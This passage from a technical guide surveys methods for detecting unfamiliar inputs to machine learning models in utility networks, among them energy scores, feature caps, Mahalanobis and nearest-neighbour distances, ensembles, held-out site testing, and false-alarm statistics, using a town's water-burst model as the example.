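Softmax depends only on the gap between the two logits, which is 8 for both readings. The energy is close to minus the larger logit, so it also reflects the much weaker response to reading B. If nearly all familiar readings had energies below −9, the monitor would accept A and flag B. Liu and colleagues show a real pair of images with probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

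The energy score fails when an unfamiliar input produces large logits. A pressure surge far beyond anything on record might give logits of 20 and 12. Its energy of −20 would make it look more familiar than reading A. Ordinary training does little to prevent this, because the training loss depends only on the model's probabilities. Adding 9 to both of reading B's logits gives reading A's and leaves the loss unchanged. Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar data by raising the correct logit. That explains why the score often works, but training doesn't control the energy of inputs absent from the training data. In their tests with photographs of textures, energy ranked the images less well than the softmax score did.

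Many yes-or-no models also have a single output, equivalent to the difference between two logits. That difference doesn't show how high the logits are overall, so an energy score adds no information beyond the model's probability.

### Scores from internal features

Unfamiliar images often make a few features unusually large, and these can produce the large logits that mislead the energy score. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, therefore cap every feature before computing the score:

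h̄ = min(h, c)

Here h is a feature and c is a cap, set so that, for example, 90% of feature values in familiar data stay below it. If a feature that is normally under 1 jumps to 6 and has a weight of 2, it adds 12 to a logit. With a cap of 1, it adds only 2. The monitor recomputes the logits and the energy from the capped features, but the model can still use the original features for its answer. In tests with 1,000 classes of photographs, the cap reduced the share of unfamiliar images missed from 58% to 31%. A lower cap, which only 65% of values stayed below, raised the share missed to 75%.

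The town would have to set the cap carefully. Bursts are so rare that a cap based on ordinary minutes could also cut off the strong responses that bursts should produce. The monitor might then reject bursts as unfamiliar.

Other methods use the features directly, because the logits leave out most of the information the features contain. With 64 features and two logits, the features can change in 62 independent directions without affecting the logits.

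The **class-wise Mahalanobis distance** applies the distance used for input monitoring to features instead of readings. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the average feature vector μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. For a new input with features h, the monitor finds the distance to the nearest class average:

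D² = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Their full method adds an ODIN-style nudge and combines distances from several layers. In one test, the formula alone detected 54.5% of unfamiliar images, compared with 86.6% for ODIN and 96.4% for the full method. A supplier that implements only the formula shouldn't expect the full method's published results. The method can also perform poorly when there are many classes. In *ReAct*'s main test, which had 1,000 classes, the method missed 87% of unfamiliar images.

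The burst model has only two classes, but its burst class may contain just 105 readings from three or four bursts, so the shared covariance would come almost entirely from ordinary minutes. If bursts differ from one another more than ordinary minutes do, a new burst could look far from both class averages.

**Nearest-neighbour detection** doesn't assume that the training features follow a distribution of any particular shape. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) scale each training example's feature vector to length 1 and store it. They scale a new input's feature vector the same way, measure its distance to the k-th closest stored vector, and flag the input if that distance is too large. They used k = 50 on a data set with 5,000 training images per class.

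That value would be too high for the town. If the run-up to a burst lasts half an hour, it contributes 30 readings, so the 50th neighbour must come from another burst or from ordinary operation. A burst much like one in the training data could then look unfamiliar. Another drawback is that scaling makes a reading whose features are all a quarter of their usual size identical to a familiar one. The energy score would probably detect the weaker response.

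**ViM** combines the two kinds of information. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, first find the main directions in which the features of the training data vary. For a new input, they measure the length of the part of its features that lies outside those directions, called the residual r. They multiply this length by a constant α to make an extra "unfamiliar" logit and include it in the softmax:

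ViM(x) = exp(α‖r‖) / (exp(α‖r‖) + Σ exp(fᵢ))

The constant α makes the extra logit as large, on average, as the largest ordinary logit in the training data. If the largest logit averages 12 and the residual averages 0.5, α is 24. Reading A, with a residual of 0.4, then gets a ViM score of 0.08, while a strange reading with the same logits but a residual of 0.7 gets 0.99. Both readings have the same energy score because it depends only on the logits. ViM ranks inputs in the same order as α‖r‖ + E(x), which is the energy score plus a correction for what the logits leave out.

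**Box abstraction** is the easiest of these methods to inspect. In *Outside the Box* (2019), the developer runs the training data through the network and records the features of correctly classified examples, separately for each class. The monitor stores boxes that enclose these features and flags an input if its features fall outside the boxes of the predicted class. With one box per class, the monitor compares each feature with a minimum and a maximum, which takes 128 comparisons for the burst model. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) uses boxes rather than more complicated shapes partly because they take little memory to store and little computation to build and check.

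An engineer can verify that the program applies the limits correctly, as with a range rule on pressure, but the limits have no obvious physical meaning. Dario and colleagues note that rules about a network's internal values are opaque and reveal little about the system's safety. A box also ignores how features vary together, so it can contain large regions without any training data.

Input monitoring is still useful alongside all of these methods, because a network may discard information that doesn't help with its task. If the burst model learned to ignore pump speed at night, an impossible value would barely change the features, but a simple range check would catch it.

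### Disagreement between models

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately, for example five networks with different random starting values. Where training data are plentiful, all five have to fit the same examples and should give similar answers. Their answers can differ more where data are sparse, so a monitor treats disagreement as a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

This can separate unfamiliar readings from ambiguous ones:

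| | Burst probabilities from five models | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous pattern | 0.48, 0.50, 0.52, 0.49, 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Unfamiliar pattern | 0.02, 0.98, 0.10, 0.95, 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

A monitor that used only the average of the ensemble's predictions would treat both readings alike. The individual predictions show that the models agree about the risk for one reading and have little basis for an answer for the other.

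Monte Carlo dropout has a similar effect using one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, and developers normally stop using it once training ends. With Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on, run the same reading through the network perhaps 30 times, and measure how much the answers vary. This avoids training several networks, but the variation is usually less informative because all the answers come from the same trained parameters.

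*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, argues that model uncertainty should be the leading method for detecting unfamiliar inputs because it directly measures a model's knowledge about a given prediction. Ideally, this uncertainty is near zero on the training data and high elsewhere, but training doesn't guarantee that. For example, if pressure always fell as flow rose in the training data, five networks with the same design and data may all confidently predict the same pattern for inputs where it doesn't hold.

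### Training with example outliers

Developers can also show a model unfamiliar inputs during training. In the method called outlier exposure, the model learns to spread its probabilities evenly across the classes for these examples. Liu and colleagues train the energy score instead, by adding a penalty to the usual training loss:

penalty = max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x_out))²

where x_in is a familiar input and x_out an example outlier. With limits of m_in = −10 and m_out = −4, reading A's energy of −12 incurs no penalty. An outlier with an energy of −9 incurs a penalty of 25, so training pushes its energy up. This directly addresses the main weakness of the energy score, because the overall size of the logits now affects the loss.

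On six sets of unfamiliar images, the penalty reduced the average share missed from 33.0% to 3.3%. Outlier exposure missed 8.5%. But the researchers took their outliers from a collection of 80 million varied web images, and no comparable collection of water-network readings seems to exist.

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* also describes a simpler design, in which an extra output learns to distinguish familiar inputs from example outliers. *phepy* reviews ways to synthesise such outliers and gives some of them more weight in training, to make the detector more precise at the edge of the familiar data. The town's supplier could use readings from other towns or corrupt its own, for example by freezing a gauge or swapping two sensors. It would have to remove any bursts from the other towns' data first, or the model would learn to treat bursts as unfamiliar. If the outliers are simulated, the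 model may also learn to recognise the simulator.

The main danger is that a detector learns only the outliers it has seen. Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026), in *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this by training with one kind of outlier and testing on another. For series with several channels, a large and varied set of outliers reduced the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector missed from 6.1% to 4.9%. On a different test, a smaller, less varied set raised that share from 3.3% to 4.2%, but mixing examples to create more variety lowered it to 3.0%. A few hundred corrupted readings of the same kind could therefore make the town's detector worse.

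### Forecasts and other numerical predictions

Dario and colleagues point out that most of these detectors were designed for image classifiers, and that few exist even for models that locate objects in images. Many infrastructure models predict a number, such as tomorrow's water demand. They have no classes, so softmax scores and class averages don't apply. Nearest neighbours and a Mahalanobis distance from one overall average still work.

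*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* suggests using the standard deviation of the predicted distribution as the score. For an ensemble whose members each predict an average and a variance, the total variance is

total variance = average of the predicted variances + variance of the predicted averages

The first term represents ordinary noise and the second represents disagreement. Using the total can hide unfamiliar inputs when noise varies during the day:

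| | Noise (standard deviation) | Disagreement (standard deviation) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary morning | 8 litres a second | 1 | 8.1 |
| Ordinary night | 2 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Unfamiliar night | 2 | 6 | 6.3 |

A threshold high enough to accept ordinary mornings would also accept the unfamiliar night. The supplier should use the disagreement alone, or set separate thresholds for different times of day.

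Deciding what counts as unfamiliar in a test is also harder. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025) tested a detector on three numerical data sets, including house prices and wine quality, by splitting each at a chosen output value. The equivalent for water demand would be to train on low-demand hours and treat high-demand hours as unfamiliar. That split would test for unusually high demand, but it would label data from a frozen gauge or a new district as familiar if demand was ordinary.

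### Time series

A burst model that reads the past hour takes a time series as input, and two recent studies suggest that the output scores developed for images often fail on such data.

In *TS-OOD*, Gungor, Rios and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on half of the classes in each of 13 multichannel data sets and treated the other half as unfamiliar. Most methods that had worked on images, including ReAct, performed poorly. The best method compressed the features of each familiar class with principal component analysis and measured the error in reconstructing a new input's features.

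Lunardi and colleagues used 158 data sets, treating each in turn as familiar and the others as unfamiliar. The table gives the chance that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar series as stranger than a random familiar one, where 50% is guesswork. Both scores come from the same classifiers, and the unfamiliar series come from the same type of source as the familiar ones:

| | Softmax probability | Class-wise Mahalanobis |
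|---|---|---|
| One channel | 54% | 92% |
| Several channels | 55% | 88% |

When the unfamiliar series were multichannel audio recordings, the softmax figure fell to 15%, so the classifiers were usually more confident on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. Energy reached 54% in a related test, little better than guessing, while an improved version of the Mahalanobis distance reached 97% to 98%.

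The two studies disagree about how to test detectors. Gungor and colleagues consider telling one data set from another too easy a test, since a heart recording looks nothing like factory readings. Lunardi and colleagues object that splitting the classes of one data set assumes identical sensors and recording conditions. The town needs both kinds of test, because a failing valve measured by the usual gauges resembles the unfamiliar classes in Gungor's study, while ordinary demand measured by new gauges is closer to the change of source in Lunardi's.

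Lunardi and colleagues also give their network a second view of each series, which shows how strongly it oscillates at different frequencies. A repeating pressure wave might stand out in this view even if the average pressure is normal. The benefit was small in their tests with several channels. With the improved Mahalanobis distance, the second view reduced the share of unfamiliar series missed from 3.6% to 3.0% when they came from different types of source, but raised it slightly when the sources were similar.

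Overlapping windows also affect how many alarms a corrupted reading causes. If the burst model runs every minute on the past 60 minutes of data, the reading stays in its input for an hour. It could cause 60 alarms, or none if the other readings in each window dilute it too much.

### Network graphs and control policies

Some models represent a utility network as a graph, with junctions as points and pipes or power lines as connections. Published tests of unfamiliar-input detectors on such models seem to be much rarer, but the structure creates predictable problems. At each layer, a typical graph model combines a junction's features with those of its neighbours. After three layers, a faulty gauge can make every junction within three pipes of it look unfamiliar, so the alarm doesn't show which gauge is faulty. If the monitor averages the features of 1,000 junctions instead, one strange junction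 barely changes the result. It would be better to score each junction against its own history and report the highest score.

The layout can also be unfamiliar even when every reading is ordinary, for example after a crew connects a new pipe. The supplier should therefore compare the graph itself with the layouts in the training data.

Physical laws provide another check on the model's answer. An operator can calculate the power imbalance in the answer without knowing the true voltages. GENCO uses this imbalance to measure its power-flow model's error. The imbalance was much larger on a new grid before the model had trained on examples from it, so an operator could monitor it during use. A small imbalance doesn't prove that the answer is right, because a model can balance the power perfectly for a load that a faulty meter misreported.

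A control policy is a model that chooses actions, such as when to change traffic lights. Its output probabilities are preferences between actions, so low confidence may only mean that several actions are equally good. For example, it hardly matters which light is green at an empty junction at 3 a.m. An ensemble that predicts the result of each action, such as total waiting time, is more informative about whether an input is unfamiliar, because its members can agree that two actions are equally good.

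A policy's actions also affect its later inputs. If it handles an unfamiliar queue badly, the queue grows and the next input is even less familiar. Early in training, a policy's many mistakes cause traffic jams that it later learns to avoid. If the developer includes records of those jams in the monitor's reference data, the monitor will treat such jams as familiar, even though the finished policy may handle them poorly.

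### Which detectors can an operator actually use?

Every detector needs some familiar data to set its threshold. Their other requirements differ considerably:

| Detector | What it reads | Other data needed | Retraining | Extra computing per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | Probabilities | None | No | Almost none |
| Energy | Logits | None | No | Almost none |
| ODIN | Logits and gradients | Example outliers, in the original version | No | A gradient calculation and a second run |
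| ReAct | Features and last-layer weights | Training inputs | No | About one more last layer |
| Class-wise Mahalanobis | Features | Labelled training data | No | A small matrix calculation per class |
| Nearest neighbours | Features | Stored training features | No | A search through the stored features |
| ViM | Features, logits and last-layer weights | Training inputs | No | About one more last layer |
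| Boxes | Features | Labelled training data | No | Two comparisons per feature and box |
| Ensemble | Several models' outputs | Labelled training data | Yes, several models | One run per model |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Repeated outputs | None | Only if trained without dropout | Perhaps 30 runs |
| Outlier training | Depends on the score | Labelled training data and example outliers | Yes | None beyond the score |

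Computing time is unlikely to be a problem for the town, which receives one reading a minute. The six fastest detectors that Gungor and colleagues timed took between 0.16 and 0.23 milliseconds per input. But 30 runs of a network may take too long for equipment that must isolate a fault on a power line within milliseconds.

Memory is the tighter limit on a small embedded controller. With 64 features, the Mahalanobis method stores about 4,200 numbers, or 17 kilobytes. A nearest-neighbour search would need about 270 megabytes to store the features of all the town's million-odd training readings. A sample of 10,000 readings would need less than 3 megabytes, but it would have to include all the burst readings. Boxes or the Mahalanobis distance are reasonable first choices for such a controller, and the energy score is worth adding if the model has more than one logit.

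If a purchased model returns only a probability or only a warning, the buyer can use the softmax score at most and has to rely mainly on input monitors. Before signing the contract, the buyer should ask for access to the logits and features, as well as the class averages and covariance of the vendor's training features. The vendor may be more willing to share these statistics than the training data.

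The buyer can't safely replace those statistics with its own. If the hilly town runs a year of its readings through the flat-town model and uses the resulting features as the reference, the monitor will treat the hilly town's ordinary readings as familiar, even though the model was never trained on anything like them.

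## How is behaviour outside the data tested before deployment?

A detector can flag an unfamiliar reading, but it doesn't show how the burst model would respond to it. The supplier has to find that out before connecting the model to the shut-off valve, by testing the model on data that differ from its training data in known ways. The most common test instead uses data as similar to the training data as possible.

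### Why random splits flatter a model

In a random split, the developer shuffles all the examples before setting some aside for testing. The test set can then contain near-copies of the training data, as it would with the town's minute-by-minute readings.

*Towards a Realistic Data-Driven Leak Localization in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) measured how the split between training and test data affects accuracy on two small simulated networks, where models identified the leaking junction from the pressures. With a random split, the training data included leaks at every junction, so each test leak closely matched training examples with slightly different demand. A stricter split limited the training leaks to a fifth of the junctions, which is closer to a real network, where most junctions have no recorded leak. The random split inflated accuracy by up to four times.

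Much of that factor arises because a classifier can only predict junctions that appear as labels in its training data. One of the pipe networks has 31 junctions, and about six of them leaked in training, so even a classifier that never confused those six would score only about 19% on leaks at all 31. Models that predicted the leak's coordinates did better under the strict split, because they can predict a location with no leaks in the training data. One of them still had an average error of 2.5 km of pipe, in a network with 40 km in total, and its errors were generally larger at junctions far from those in its training data.

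### A split for the town

Developers can test how a model behaves outside its training data by holding out whole conditions. *Efficient Numerical Calibration of Water Delivery Network Using Short-Burst Hydrant Trials* (2024) calibrates a hydraulic model on all but one scenario, tests it on the remaining one, and repeats this for each scenario. A second experiment leaves out one sensor at a time.

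The town's own record has too few bursts for such a test. Suppose five other towns share three years of readings each, with 30 bursts between them. The supplier could then run five tests:

| Change to imitate | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Next year | Everything before last October | October to March in the supplier's own town |
| Unfamiliar season | March to November | December to February |
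| New site | All towns but one, in rotation | The remaining town |
| New equipment | Stations with one make of pressure gauge | Stations with another make |
| New layout | Readings from before a town connected a new district | The year after |

Each burst and the hours around it have to go entirely into one part of the data. A gap of a few days between training and test periods prevents the same cold spell or repair from appearing in both. The supplier should also calculate its scaling constants and warning thresholds from the training part alone, so that information about the test data doesn't leak into the model.

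The winter test shows how a model performs in a season missing from its training data, but if all the winters on record were mild, it doesn't show how the model performs in hard frost. A poor result might also have little to do with cold, because demand over Christmas differs from demand in November.

Another limitation of the rotation is that the supplier will probably use none of the five or six models it produces, each trained without one town. The model that goes into service will have been trained on all the data. The rotation therefore tests the supplier's method of building models. To test the final model, the supplier needs a further block of data, such as one town's last winter, that it has never used to choose between designs.

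### Power-flow models on unseen grids

Electricity researchers have run the clearest experiments of this kind. In *Evaluating Physics-Informed Graph Neural Networks for Robust Power Flow Prediction*, Okoyomon, Yaniv and Goebel (2025) tested neural networks that calculate the voltage at every point of a local grid, or feeder, from the power that customers draw or feed in. They used 3,000 simulated cases, 300 from each of ten feeders. In the first test, they shuffled all the cases before splitting them into training and test sets. In the second, they trained on nine feeders and tested on the tenth, and repeated this for each feeder. They used training sets of the same size in both tests and trained every model five times with different random starting values.

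They compared four versions of the same network with LinDistFlow, a simplified linear formula that needs no training. The table gives the typical voltage error as a percentage of the nominal voltage:

| | Known feeders | Unseen feeder |
|---|---|---|
| Best network on known feeders | 0.26% | 1.58% |
| Best network on unseen feeders | 0.42% | 1.37% |
| LinDistFlow | 0.10% | 0.10% |

Errors grew by a factor of three to eleven across all versions and measures. On unseen feeders, no version stayed within 1%, the tolerance of a common smart meter. The network that did best on known feeders was less accurate on unseen ones than assuming the nominal voltage everywhere.

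The comparison somewhat favours the formula, because it receives the settings of each feeder's transformer and the networks don't. A network can learn the transformer's effect from examples on a known feeder, but it can't infer the effect on a new one. Even so, the result is a good reason to include a simple method in every test. The town's supplier could compare its model with a fixed alarm on high flow, using the same held-out towns.

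The averages also don't show the largest errors. The network with the best typical accuracy on known feeders produced the study's three largest voltage errors, all on unseen feeders. The worst was 64% of the nominal voltage. The study's two simple formulas were never wrong by more than 5.8%.

In *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow*, Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2026) tested whether more varied training data would help models handle an unfamiliar power grid. They trained three models on grids with 30, 57 and 118 connection points, then tested them on a grid with 500. Training on all three small grids was generally no better than training on the largest of them alone, and it didn't match training on the 500-point grid itself. Randomly varying the electrical properties of the lines during training helped more, reducing one model's average power imbalance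 on the large grid by 54.6%. Randomly removing lines and generators had no consistent benefit, possibly because some of the resulting grids could not have worked.

The two studies appear to disagree about whether building physics into training helps. Okoyomon and colleagues added a small penalty for violating the power equations and found no improvement distinguishable from chance. Sanghi and colleagues trained directly on the power imbalance, and two of their three models improved. But they also scored the models by power imbalance, so the training target and the test measure were the same. In their tests, the imbalance at the worst point was up to 45 times the average (775 compared with 17).

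On its three training grids, the best of three models in *Building a hierarchical exchange into a graph neural network for power flow* (2026) had about half the error of a very crude rule that always predicts each point's average value. On two unseen grids, the same model's error was four times and 14 times the rule's.

Models tend to perform better when the test conditions differ less from the training data. *Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) trained a model on intact grids to plan generation at the lowest cost, then tested it on the same grids with one component out of service. Its plans stayed within 3% of the optimal cost on two datasets. On a third, where the outages changed the power flows more, the gap reached 6.9% for a grid with 118 connection points. An operator considering such a model can reasonably start with single outages on its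 own grid, but success there isn't evidence that the model will work on a different grid.

### Leak detectors on other networks

Water researchers have less evidence, but some of it comes from real networks. The University of Waterloo thesis *Leak Detection and Localization in Water Distribution Networks* used underwater sound recorded in three real networks to evaluate over 33,000 leak detectors within and across them. The choice of sound features raised the average F1 score across networks by up to 37%. With eight different leak scenarios in the training data, a neural network reached an F1 score of 0.87 in the test on several networks, compared with 0.72 for the better of two methods that used hand-designed features. If a utility picks the best of thousands of detectors by their scores on these three networks, that detector will probably score somewhat lower on a fourth.

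*Verifiable abstention makes AI leak diagnosis accountable in urban water distribution networks* tested a system that names the zone of a leak but can decline to answer. On one simulated network, a simpler method that had to answer every time found the right zone for 31.7% of leaks. On the independent benchmark L-Town, forced answers were right for 5 of 33 leaks. When the system could decline, it answered for 4 of the 33 and was right each time. Four correct answers are weak evidence, and the paper's 95% interval for the accuracy of such answers has a lower bound of 39.8%.

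Staged leaks are a more direct test. *High Precision Detection Pipe Bursts Based on Small Sample Diagnostic Method* adapted a detector to a real water district, using some of that district's data, and then tested it on five staged leaks. The detector caught four. The fifth was small, far from the sensors and staged at peak demand, and no sensor's readings changed noticeably, so a better model might not have caught it either.

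### Damaged readings and combined conditions

Held-out data tests only conditions that someone has recorded. The supplier can simulate sensor faults by altering recordings of bursts that the model catches, making the fault larger in steps. For example, it might add 0.1 bar to every pressure reading, then 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, or hold the reading constant for 5, 15 and 60 minutes. Each altered recording differs from the original only in the simulated fault, so the fault must cause any change in the warning. The supplier can plot the results as a curve to see how large an error the model tolerates, and use this to decide how often to calibrate the gauges.

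In the leak-diagnosis study's simulations, described above, the share of leaks placed in the right zone fell from 94% to 82% to 71% as sensor noise grew from 2 to 5 to 10 centimetres of water pressure.

A damaged recording can't reproduce feedback. If a real gauge read 0.2 bar too low, the automatic controller would speed up the pump, which would change the flow. In the recording, pump speed and flow stay the same.

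Conditions also occur together. Suppose the supplier picks five factors (season, demand, pump speed, gauge fault and valve position) with four values each, which makes 1,024 combinations. A well-chosen set of 16 scenarios contains every pair of values from different factors, such as frost with a half-closed valve. But those scenarios contain at most a quarter of the possible triples, so the supplier should add scenarios for any missing triple that its engineers consider dangerous.

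### Simulators and searches for failure

A simulator can include feedback and events that nobody would stage on a live network. The main example for electricity is Grid2Op, built by the French transmission operator RTE. According to *RL2Grid* (2025), Grid2Op simulates disconnections, maintenance and overloads from extreme weather, and enforces practical limits such as a waiting time before an operator can reconnect a line. Passing such a test is evidence about the simulated grid, so any error in the simulator carries over to conclusions about the real grid, as it does with training on simulated data.

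In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) used the Grid2Op simulator to test an existing AI agent that relieves overloaded lines. They ran 35 episodes on a grid with 14 connection points, each lasting up to 8,064 five-minute steps, or four weeks. The faults they introduced affected only the measurements the agent received, not the simulated grid. The work is part of AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project on AI for operating real networks.

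The researchers produced faults in three ways. The first picked a measurement at random and either set it to zero or multiplied it by a random factor, for half an hour on average. The second changed all measurements at every step by up to 10%, in the direction that made the agent's best action look worse. The third used a learning system trained to find the moments and types of fault that hurt the agent most.

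| Faults | Changed decisions per 1,000 steps | Performance compared with no faults |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with a 20% chance of a new one at each step | 6.1 | Survival time about 95% |
| Small changes at every step | 1.7 | Survival time and total reward above 90% |
| Learned search | 53.4 | Survival time and both reward measures below 30% |

A developer who had tested only random faults would have thought the agent fairly robust. Random faults at every step changed 33.7 decisions per 1,000, more than half as many as the learned search changed, but did far less harm. The timing of the faults presumably explains part of the difference. Their size may also explain some of it, because only the learned search could replace measurements with very large numbers.

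A search for failures can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will occur, because the search is designed to pick bad moments. An attacker would also pick such moments, so the result is most directly relevant to security. For accidental faults, engineers have to judge whether each failure found could really happen. If a search finds nothing, the model may be sound or the search may have been too weak. Tjhay and colleagues' second method, for example, found little wrong with an agent that the third method broke easily.

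### Trial operation

In the last kind of test, often called shadow operation, the supplier connects the model to the live readings and records its output, but leaves control of the valve unchanged. This exposes the model to the real gauges, data links and this year's customers, all of which a simulator can get wrong. It is the best way to count false warnings. Because the model's warnings don't close the valve, the supplier can also see whether a burst follows. During the trial, a main that is about to burst will burst unless the controllers notice the danger themselves, and they shouldn't ignore other evidence of it for the sake of the trial.

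Even a long trial reveals little about missed bursts, however, because only one or two bursts happen a year. It also can't show what happens after the model acts. Closing the valve changes the flow and pressure readings the model receives next, and controllers may become less watchful once they know the valve closes by itself. A trial from April to September would miss the season that matters most, so the supplier should run it through at least one winter.

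### What the ISO draft adds

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has drafted a standard on such tests, ISO/IEC 24029-3, which covers statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. ISO (2025) circulated the draft for comment in December 2025. The text could still change at that stage, so a supplier should check for a published version before citing it. Following an ISO standard gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act only if it becomes a harmonised standard.

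The draft separates robustness inside the intended domain, including robustness to rare events there, from robustness outside it. Inputs count as outside the domain even if only their frequencies change. In the draft's example, a speech recogniser meant for equal numbers of men and women receives 80% male speakers. A winter in the town with far more frosty days than the intended mix would also count as outside, even though frost is in the operational design domain (ODD).

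ISO would require developers to set and justify their thresholds before the assessment, so that they could not see a 15% loss of accuracy and then decide that 20% is acceptable. They would have to test meaningful combinations of disturbances and, whenever possible, each disturbance separately. After deployment, they would regularly repeat the assessment on data from actual use, with the same thresholds.

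One of the draft's main measures, the drop in performance between normal and abnormal conditions, can mislead if used alone. A burst model that never issues a warning misses every burst in both conditions, so its detection rate doesn't drop. The town should set a minimum detection rate for each condition as well as a maximum drop. The draft sets no numerical thresholds and has no rule for how many tests are enough.

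### How many tests are enough?

Statistics gives a simple answer for tests without failures. If a model fails with probability p in each test, and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. The test numbers given earlier for the town's monitor follow from this rule: 300 tests without a failure support an upper bound of 1%, and about 30,000 support a bound of 1 in 10,000. If one of the 30,000 fails, the supplier needs about 47,000 tests in total to support the same bound. If the supplier repairs the model, it must restart the count, because the earlier tests were run on a different model.

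The rule also applies to periods of time. Three months of trial operation without a false warning support an upper bound of about one per month, provided that false warnings occur independently and at a steady rate.

The 30,000 readings the town collects in three weeks amount to far fewer than 30,000 independent tests. Demand, weather and the state of the pipes hardly change from one minute to the next, so a model that is right at 8:00 will nearly always be right at 8:01. If the supplier counts each day as one test, three weeks without a failure show only that failures occur on fewer than about 14% of days. At one test a day, 30,000 tests would take 82 years. Even days aren't fully independent, because a cold spell can last a week.

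The same problem affects tests on new sites. On the feeder that Okoyomon and colleagues found hardest, one network had a typical voltage error of 12.4%, and in half of the 300 cases the error was between 12.35% and 12.49%. The errors are so similar that the 300 cases amount to little more than one test of how the network handles a new feeder. The whole study contains ten such tests.

The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the tests. Suppose the supplier has 30,000 independent tests without a failure, but only 60 of them involve frost. The overall bound is 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. The bound for frost alone is 3/60, or 1 in 20, which is 500 times weaker, and it is the relevant one during a cold spell. If the town connects a new district or replaces its pipes, the old bound no longer applies, and there may be no tests of the new conditions.

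## How reliable are the detectors, and what can be guaranteed?

Before the town's supplier relies on a runtime monitor, it needs to know how many unfamiliar readings the monitor misses and how many ordinary ones it rejects. Most published results instead report how well a detector's scores separate two sets of test data, a measure that can make the detector look much better than it would be in a control room.

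### From scores to alarms

Most detectors give each input a strangeness score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) rates the scores without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs detected against the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, with ties counting half:

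AUROC = P(s_out > s_in) + ½ P(s_out = s_in)

A perfect detector scores 100% and guesswork scores 50%.

Since an operator has to choose a threshold, many papers also report the **false-alarm rate at 95% detection**. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) defines this as the share of familiar inputs flagged when the threshold catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. Other papers use almost the same abbreviation for the reverse. Li and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar inputs and report the share of unfamiliar ones that the detector also accepts. A reported 60% can therefore mean either that the detector flags 60% of familiar inputs or that it misses 60% of unfamiliar ones. The town could set Li and colleagues' threshold with ordinary readings alone, but it would need examples of unfamiliar readings to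 set Novello and colleagues' threshold.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow normal distributions with the same spread, a detector with an AUROC of 95% that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs also wrongly flags 25% of familiar ones. With an AUROC of 99%, it still wrongly flags 5%.

The burst model receives 1,440 readings a day, so a 5% false-alarm rate means 72 false alarms a day. Suppose one reading in 10,000 is unfamiliar and the monitor catches 95% of those. Then

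share of alarms that are true = (0.0001 × 0.95) / (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.002

Only about 0.2% of alarms are true, so controllers would have to check about 500 alarms a week to find one unfamiliar reading. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000, or one false alarm a week.

This calculation treats every reading as a separate event. One reading in 10,000 adds up to about 53 minutes a year, which could all fall within a single hour. The supplier could therefore wait for five flagged readings in a row. If false alarms were independent, five in a row would occur about once in six years, but in practice false alarms come in clusters.

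### Measuring the effect on safety

The AUROC also ignores whether the model's answer was wrong. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that take this into account. When every answer is simply right or wrong, they are:

- **Safety gain**: the share of all inputs on which the model is wrong and the monitor rejects its answer.
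- **Residual hazard**: the share on which the model is wrong and the monitor accepts its answer.
- **Availability cost**: the share on which the model is right and the monitor rejects its answer.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's error rate.

In this simple version, rejecting a correct answer never reduces safety. That is false in the town, where the street floods if the monitor rejects a correct burst warning. The general definition handles this by comparing what happens afterwards:

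safety gain = average over inputs of (safety with the monitor − safety without it)

This value can be negative. Developers can estimate it by running the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor and counting the accidents it prevented and its unnecessary interventions. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), by Guerin and colleagues, describes several studies that did so and stresses that the results apply only to the model and operating conditions tested. A vendor's figures from another town would therefore be weak evidence.

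### Three monitors on runway images

Dario and colleagues used the simple version to test three monitors on a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They used only the 64% of training images inside the operational design domain (ODD) and kept all images of each runway together when dividing the data. The network trained on 22 runways, and the main test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others.

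The position check compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the ODD's limits. The image check, described earlier, set limits on brightness, saturation, entropy and edges. The feature check used boxes around the network's internal values.

The model was wrong on 20.2% of the test images. The last column of the table, calculated from the published figures, shows the errors that would remain if a monitor rejected the same number of images at random.

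| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected | Errors missed by random rejection |
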